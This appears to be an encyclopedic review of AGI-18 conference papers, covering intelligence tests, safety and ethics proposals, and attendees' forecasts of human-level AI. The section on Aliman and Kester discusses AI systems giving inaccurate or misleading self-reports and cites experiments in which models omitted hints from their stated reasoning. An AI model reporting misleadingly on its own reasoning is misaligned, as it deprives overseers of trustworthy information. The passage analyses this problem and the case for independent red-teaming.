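Vadinský first repeated the 2011 experiments in a March 2018 journal article, which has the same main title as the prize paper, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*. Four of the agents performed much as Legg and Veness had reported, but the results for MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, differed.

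For the prize paper, Vadinský used text patterns to classify a sample of 200,000 test programs. One of the simplest, `%.,#`, generates a random number, gives it as the reward and only then reads the agent's action, so the agent's actions cannot affect its reward. Another, `,+.#`, reads the action, adds one and gives the result as the reward, so the agent only has to find the action with the highest reward and repeat it. The table gives the estimated share of three kinds of program, which can overlap.

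| Kind of program | Original test | After both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is always random | 17% | 4% |
| Reward depends trivially on the action | 34% | 41% |
| Contains code whose effect later code overwrites | 74% | 20% |

One repair, SEP-ext, simplifies programs by removing code that has no effect. This should not change an agent's score, but average scores differed by about 1.5 points after 100,000 rounds. Vadinský concluded that the repair had altered the mix of programs, and advised against comparing the new scores directly with the old ones.

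The other repair, SDP, rejects many of the programs whose rewards are always random. Average scores rose by a further 8.7 points, which Vadinský took as confirmation that the repair worked. But every agent averages zero on these programs, so removing them raises any positive average. Because all agents' scores rise in the same proportion, their ranking should not change. SDP is useful because it reduces wasted computing time and noise in the results.

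Neither repair deals with the trivial programs, whose share grew. These are harder to fix because the formula itself gives short programs the most weight, and many of the shortest BF programs are trivial. Legg and Veness had warned that the choice of programming language can strongly affect the results and that there is no standard choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for favouring simple ones.

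The test has remained in use on a small scale. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (2024), Vadinský and Zeman applied the repaired version to two deep reinforcement learning methods, VPG and PPO, and to an older method, Q-learning. All three reached similar maximum scores with enough training, but their scores differed widely when training was short. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG. These results agree with earlier research on the methods, which is some evidence that the test measures learning ability. The theory behind the formula also has influential supporters. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place the theory's ideal agent at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence.

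José Hernández-Orallo, a member of the AGI-18 programme committee, has taken a related approach that replaces the minimal programming language with a language model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a test in which a system has to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The program behind this sequence is a phrase in ordinary language, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". The difficulty of a question, in bits, combines the improbability of the phrase under the language model, given the sequence, with the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model processes to produce the answer. A phrase that is short and natural for people therefore counts as simple, even though a BF program with the same output would be enormous.

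Hernández-Orallo gave the questions to twelve language models. Questions that were harder by this measure had lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.79). The models' scores also agreed fairly well with an existing index of AI capability (a correlation of 0.76). A model with only 14 billion parameters could certify questions that the strongest of the twelve could not answer. The method avoids the trivial programs that fill much of the AIQ test, but its measure depends on one model's knowledge of human culture. The method also tests only whether a system can find a pattern, whereas the AIQ test requires an agent to act and learn from the consequences.

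## Safety and ethics papers, and attendees' forecasts of human-level AI

Four of the 29 AGI-18 papers dealt with safety, ethics or the wider consequences of AGI. The conference schedule lists three of them among the ten posters. The fourth, on simulated civilisations, was a talk, but safety was only a small part of it. None of the 19 talks was mainly about safety. An agent could score highly on the AIQ test and still be dangerous, because the test counts only the rewards the agent earns.

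### The safety symposium

The symposium on "AI Safety and Societal Impacts" that Iklé and colleagues listed in their preface was probably the panel that GoodAI says it organised, "AI Race and Societal Impacts". The names are similar, and Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) describes the symposium as covering the opportunities and risks of a global race for AI.

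The panel included finalists from a GoodAI competition on how to avoid the dangers of such a race. The competition drew 59 submissions, and GoodAI awarded $15,000 in prizes. According to Rosa, one topic of discussion was whether to publish an "evil AI".

One finalist, a safety researcher, wrote in *HLAI 2018 Field Report* that even people working on AGI had "confused ideas about how it's dangerous". Rosa replied under the post that many researchers did ignore safety, usually because they had not spent enough time on it, and that it was possible to change their minds. These are two people's impressions, but they are consistent with how little of the programme covered safety.

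Jan Romportl of the Czech company AI Startup Incubator told journalists before the conference that intelligence and values are completely independent, so nobody can guarantee that an AGI will be friendly. Technický týdeník reports that he still favoured taking the risk, because AGI might be humanity's only way to solve problems that threaten its existence.

### An AI that reports on itself

Aliman and Kester (2018), in *Hybrid Strategies Towards Safe "Self-Aware" Superintelligent Systems*, addressed two parts of the alignment problem that earlier researchers had identified. These were value specification, which means giving an AI goals that match what people want, and error tolerance, which means designing it so that a mistake in those goals does not cause great harm. They expected self-awareness to help mainly with error tolerance.

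They gave "self-awareness" a technical meaning that does not require consciousness. A self-aware AGI measures how well its own functions serve its goals (self-assessment), changes its behaviour in response (self-management), and tells designated people what it has found and decided. For example, if a delivery robot's camera started to fail in heavy rain, the robot would notice that it was detecting fewer obstacles, slow down, and report the fault and its decision to an operator.

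The paper claims seven advantages for this design. The reports would make the system transparent and its decisions explainable, which would give people reason to trust it and test it in more settings. Regular communication would make it easier to control. The system could also react when there was no time for a person to step in, and its errors would be easier to trace. Designers could add a model of human limitations so the AGI could adapt its explanations to its audience.

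Most of these benefits depend on accurate reports, which the definition does not guarantee. Aliman and Kester required the AGI to communicate its findings and concluded that it would therefore not be a black box. But its reports may be wrong, either because the system has poor access to its own workings or because a misleading report serves its goals better.

Experiments on language models suggest that this is a serious problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested self-knowledge more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal pattern for a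 concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Later models may do better, but an operator would still need an independent way to check what they report.

Aliman and Kester proposed outside checks. Developers would assume from the start that someone will attack the system, and would make sure it resists tricks already known to fool narrow AI. After deployment, an external "red team" would periodically stage attacks, for instance by putting the AGI in unfamiliar situations to provoke unethical behaviour. The team might also try to manipulate the developers, to expose biases in how they trained the system. A separate program would test the AGI's abilities regularly and raise an alarm if they rose unexpectedly.

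Red-teaming has since become routine at the leading AI companies. It can supply the independent evidence that self-reports lack. But Aliman and Kester ultimately wanted the AGI to run such tests on itself, so the tests would depend on the self-knowledge they were meant to check.

To address value specification, Aliman and Kester focused on the people who choose the goals. Humans have cognitive biases, often behave unethically without noticing, and may not know which values they hold. Aliman and Kester therefore recommended improving the developers, at first through training against bias, brain stimulation or drugs that aid thinking, and later perhaps through brain-computer interfaces. The AGI could also teach developers by giving them personal feedback in games.

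This last proposal is circular, because an AGI with slightly wrong values could pass them on to the people responsible for correcting them. The authors wanted regular safety checks on the AGI while it taught, but someone would have to specify the right values before anyone could check for wrong ones. The case for training developers against bias by other means is stronger because it does not depend on the AGI.

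The paper reports no experiment, and Aliman and Kester did not present their framework as complete. According to the AGI Conference's schedule, they returned to the subject at AGI-19, presenting *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* as a poster and giving a talk, *Orthogonality-Based Disentanglement of Responsibilities for Ethical Intelligent Systems*, with Peter Werkhoven and Roman Yampolskiy.

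### Morality from competition

In *A Comprehensive Ethical Framework for AI Entities* (2018), Andrej Dameski, a doctoral student at the University of Bologna, tried to derive a moral system for machines from a few axioms. Dameski objected that most ethical theories focus either on those who act or on those their actions affect. The framework covers both and applies to people, animals and machines, whether or not they are conscious.

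Dameski assumed that every system seeks the highest possible "quality of life", which consists of continuing to exist and achieving its goals. Systems need resources for this, and they come into conflict because resources are limited. A compromise that lets each of them carry on becomes a moral rule. Two robots that need the same charging point, for example, might agree to take turns. Together, such rules make up a group's moral system.

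The main weakness is that a compromise can be stable without being fair. If one robot could easily destroy the other, the weaker one might accept an hour of charging a week, and the axioms would make this a moral rule too. Dameski added that more powerful systems have more responsibility and should consider the quality of life of everyone involved. That would rule out the unfair bargain, but it does not follow from the axioms. Dameski also wanted the framework to unite the main ethical theories and wanted a computer to be able to apply it, but the paper offers only a diagram of how the theories fit together, and no program.

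### Empathy as shared belief

Anton Kolonin, one of the researchers on the OpenCog language project, wanted an AI assistant to have empathy and compassion for its user. Kolonin (2018), in *Resource-Constrained Social Evidence Based Cognitive Model for Empathy-Driven Artificial Intelligence*, gave a formula for how strongly an agent believes a claim *k*:

Gₖ = Eₖ · (Σᵢ Qᵢₖ) · (Σⱼ Rⱼₖ · Sⱼ)

Here Eₖ is the strength of the direct evidence, and Qᵢₖ measures how well the claim fits each of the agent's core beliefs. Rⱼₖ is how strongly person *j* supports the claim, and Sⱼ is how close that person is to the agent, which depends on how many core beliefs they share. Suppose the evidence is 0.8 and the total fit is 0.5. If one person with a closeness of 0.9 fully supports the claim, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If that person's closeness is 0.1 instead, the result is 0.04.

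The agent in Kolonin's model has limited memory, so it keeps its strongest beliefs and forgets weak ones. Kolonin concluded that a varied community with no outside influence will tend to split into groups that share almost no values. A version of the model was already in use in Aigents, a program that selects news based on the interests of its user and the user's contacts.

The formula describes trust between like-minded people, which is a poor substitute for compassion. An agent can care about someone without believing what they say, and a stranger with different beliefs may need help most. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a claim with no connection to the agent's core beliefs makes the middle term zero, and the agent rejects the claim however strong the evidence is. A malicious user would also teach the agent malicious preferences, although Kolonin expected that what an agent learned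 from its user could not be turned to evil. The paper compares the model informally with known social behaviour and leaves numerical simulation to later work.

### Civilisations in fast-forward

Spigler (2018), in *The Temporal Singularity*, considered a society of AGIs living in a simulation that runs faster than the outside world. If it ran 100 times faster, its inhabitants could do a century of research in one of our years. They might use some of that time to design better computers, which would speed up the simulation further. Eventually, thousands or even millions of years could pass inside while very little time passed outside. Unlike most accounts of a technological singularity, this one does not require the agents to become more intelligent.

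Spigler estimated the computing power needed to start the process. A common estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁶ operations per second, so 10¹⁸ would support 100 agents at normal speed, or ten at ten times that speed. Allowing for larger or faster groups, Spigler put the requirement at 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ and expected the world's fastest supercomputer to reach it between 2020 and 2040. The US supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. This did not set off a runaway, which is unsurprising because Spigler's calculation assumes that someone already knows how to build the agents.

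A harder problem is that faster thought does not speed up the outside world. Suppose a project takes ten years, including one year of laboratory tests and manufacturing. It would still take a year even if the simulation were infinitely fast. Spigler acknowledged that this might limit the speed-up, but noted that mathematics, computer science and philosophy need little new data from outside. This distinction was sensible, as AI has since made especially fast progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can check many of the results.

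Spigler also suggested two possible reasons why we have found no sign of other civilisations. They may live in simulations that run so fast that travel between stars would seem unbearably slow to them, or the technology may have destroyed them. But Spigler predicted that such a civilisation would quickly build huge structures around its star to collect energy, which we could detect from their heat. If so, our failure to find any is harder to explain, unless such civilisations are rare or short-lived.

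Spigler warned that people outside could not keep track of events in the simulation and that society might be unable to absorb so much new technology at once. Surprisingly, Spigler did not mention harm to the inhabitants, despite considering them as real as any other intelligent agents and suggesting using simulated civilisations to try out new forms of society.

### What attendees expected

GoodAI and SingularityNET ran an online poll during the joint conference. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* reports that 37% of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years and another 28% within twenty, while 2% thought it would never exist. Future Timeline gives the first figure as nearly 40% and the period as "five to ten years". Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI told Velinger that, by the middle of the conference, over 40% had chosen five to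 ten years. If that was the wording, the 37% excludes anyone who expected human-level AI in under five years, and the share expecting it within ten years could be higher.

The organisers published no sample size with these figures. GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) called the poll a "practice survey" for a later one of the general public. Respondents had chosen both to attend a conference on human-level AI and to answer the poll, and people who think human-level AI is centuries away have less reason to do either.

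An earlier poll shows how much the second step can matter. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, 60 of the more than 200 people registered for the 2011 AGI conference replied, and nearly half of those 60 expected AGI before 2030. If 200 people had registered and exactly half of the respondents expected AGI before 2030, the share among all registrants could have been anywhere from 15% to 85%, depending on the views of those who did not reply.

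In responses to the Prague poll's question about threats, military uses came first with 59%, followed by surveillance with 39%. Both concern what people might do with AI, whereas Romportl worried about an AI with values of its own.

The speakers disagreed far more than the headline figures suggest. Irakli Beridze, who headed a UN centre for AI and robotics, saw no sign that AGI was near. In a light-hearted final round, Kenneth Stanley guessed between 20 and 2,000 years, Tomas Mikolov 50 years, and Ryota Kanai 2030. Ben Goertzel jokingly chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, but his serious forecast was that human-level AI would arrive in less than ten years.

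### A more careful survey

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees at HLAI 2018 and at two mainstream AI conferences held in Stockholm that July, ICML and IJCAI. They approached people at random, which reduced self-selection but did not remove it. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed the survey, including 45 of the 120 from HLAI. The HLAI completion rate was therefore 37.5%, although the paper gives 50.6%.

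The survey asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. It avoided the term AGI. "Narrow" means many separate systems could do the tasks between them, and "broad" means a single system could do them all. The table gives the median answers, in years from 2018.

| Share of paid tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
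|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90%, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90%, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99%, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99%, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

HLAI attendees gave earlier dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimated the difference with a regression that controlled for occupation, region and gender. If the regression used natural logarithms, HLAI attendees expected to wait about half as long as the others in the four more demanding cases. This would put their typical forecast for a single system that can do 90% of tasks at somewhat under 20 years, close to the result of the Prague poll. The agreement makes the poll more credible as a measure of opinion at the conference, but it also shows that attendees' opinion was far from typical.

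The paper adds that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, based on the number of years between each person's 10% and 90% dates. This gap was also about half as long for HLAI attendees. A forecast of "10 to 40 years" has half the gap of "20 to 80 years", but in both forecasts the later date is four times as far away as the earlier one. In proportion to their forecasts, HLAI attendees were about as uncertain as everyone else.

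Many respondents were overconfident about the near future. The survey asked for the probability of several milestones, such as cars that could drive anywhere without a human driver by the end of 2021. Of the 157 experts, 41 answered 0% or 100% to at least one of these questions.

### The forecasts in December 2026

The ten-year period in the Prague poll ends in August 2028, so it is too early to say whether the 37% were right. Respondents to the larger survey thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, and expected this to rise to 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. These figures are hard to check because there is no agreed way to count tasks. AI can now do much of the work of programmers and mathematicians, but robots still cannot do most physical jobs.

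Progress since 2018 has been much faster than Mikolov's guess of 50 years would suggest. Many respondents expected a single system able to do 90% of tasks to arrive 7.5 years later than a collection of narrow ones. But so far, general-purpose models have led progress, and the same model can write a program, prove a theorem and translate a letter.

Goertzel told an interviewer in Prague that researchers already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them in new ways. He was partly right, since the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, dates from 2017. But most of the progress came from making such networks larger and training them more, rather than from combining different algorithms.

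Informed forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all work still differ by a decade or more. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, as Pavel Kordík of the Czech Technical University pointed out in 2018. He thought human-level AI might come in five years or later, because the term was so hard to define.
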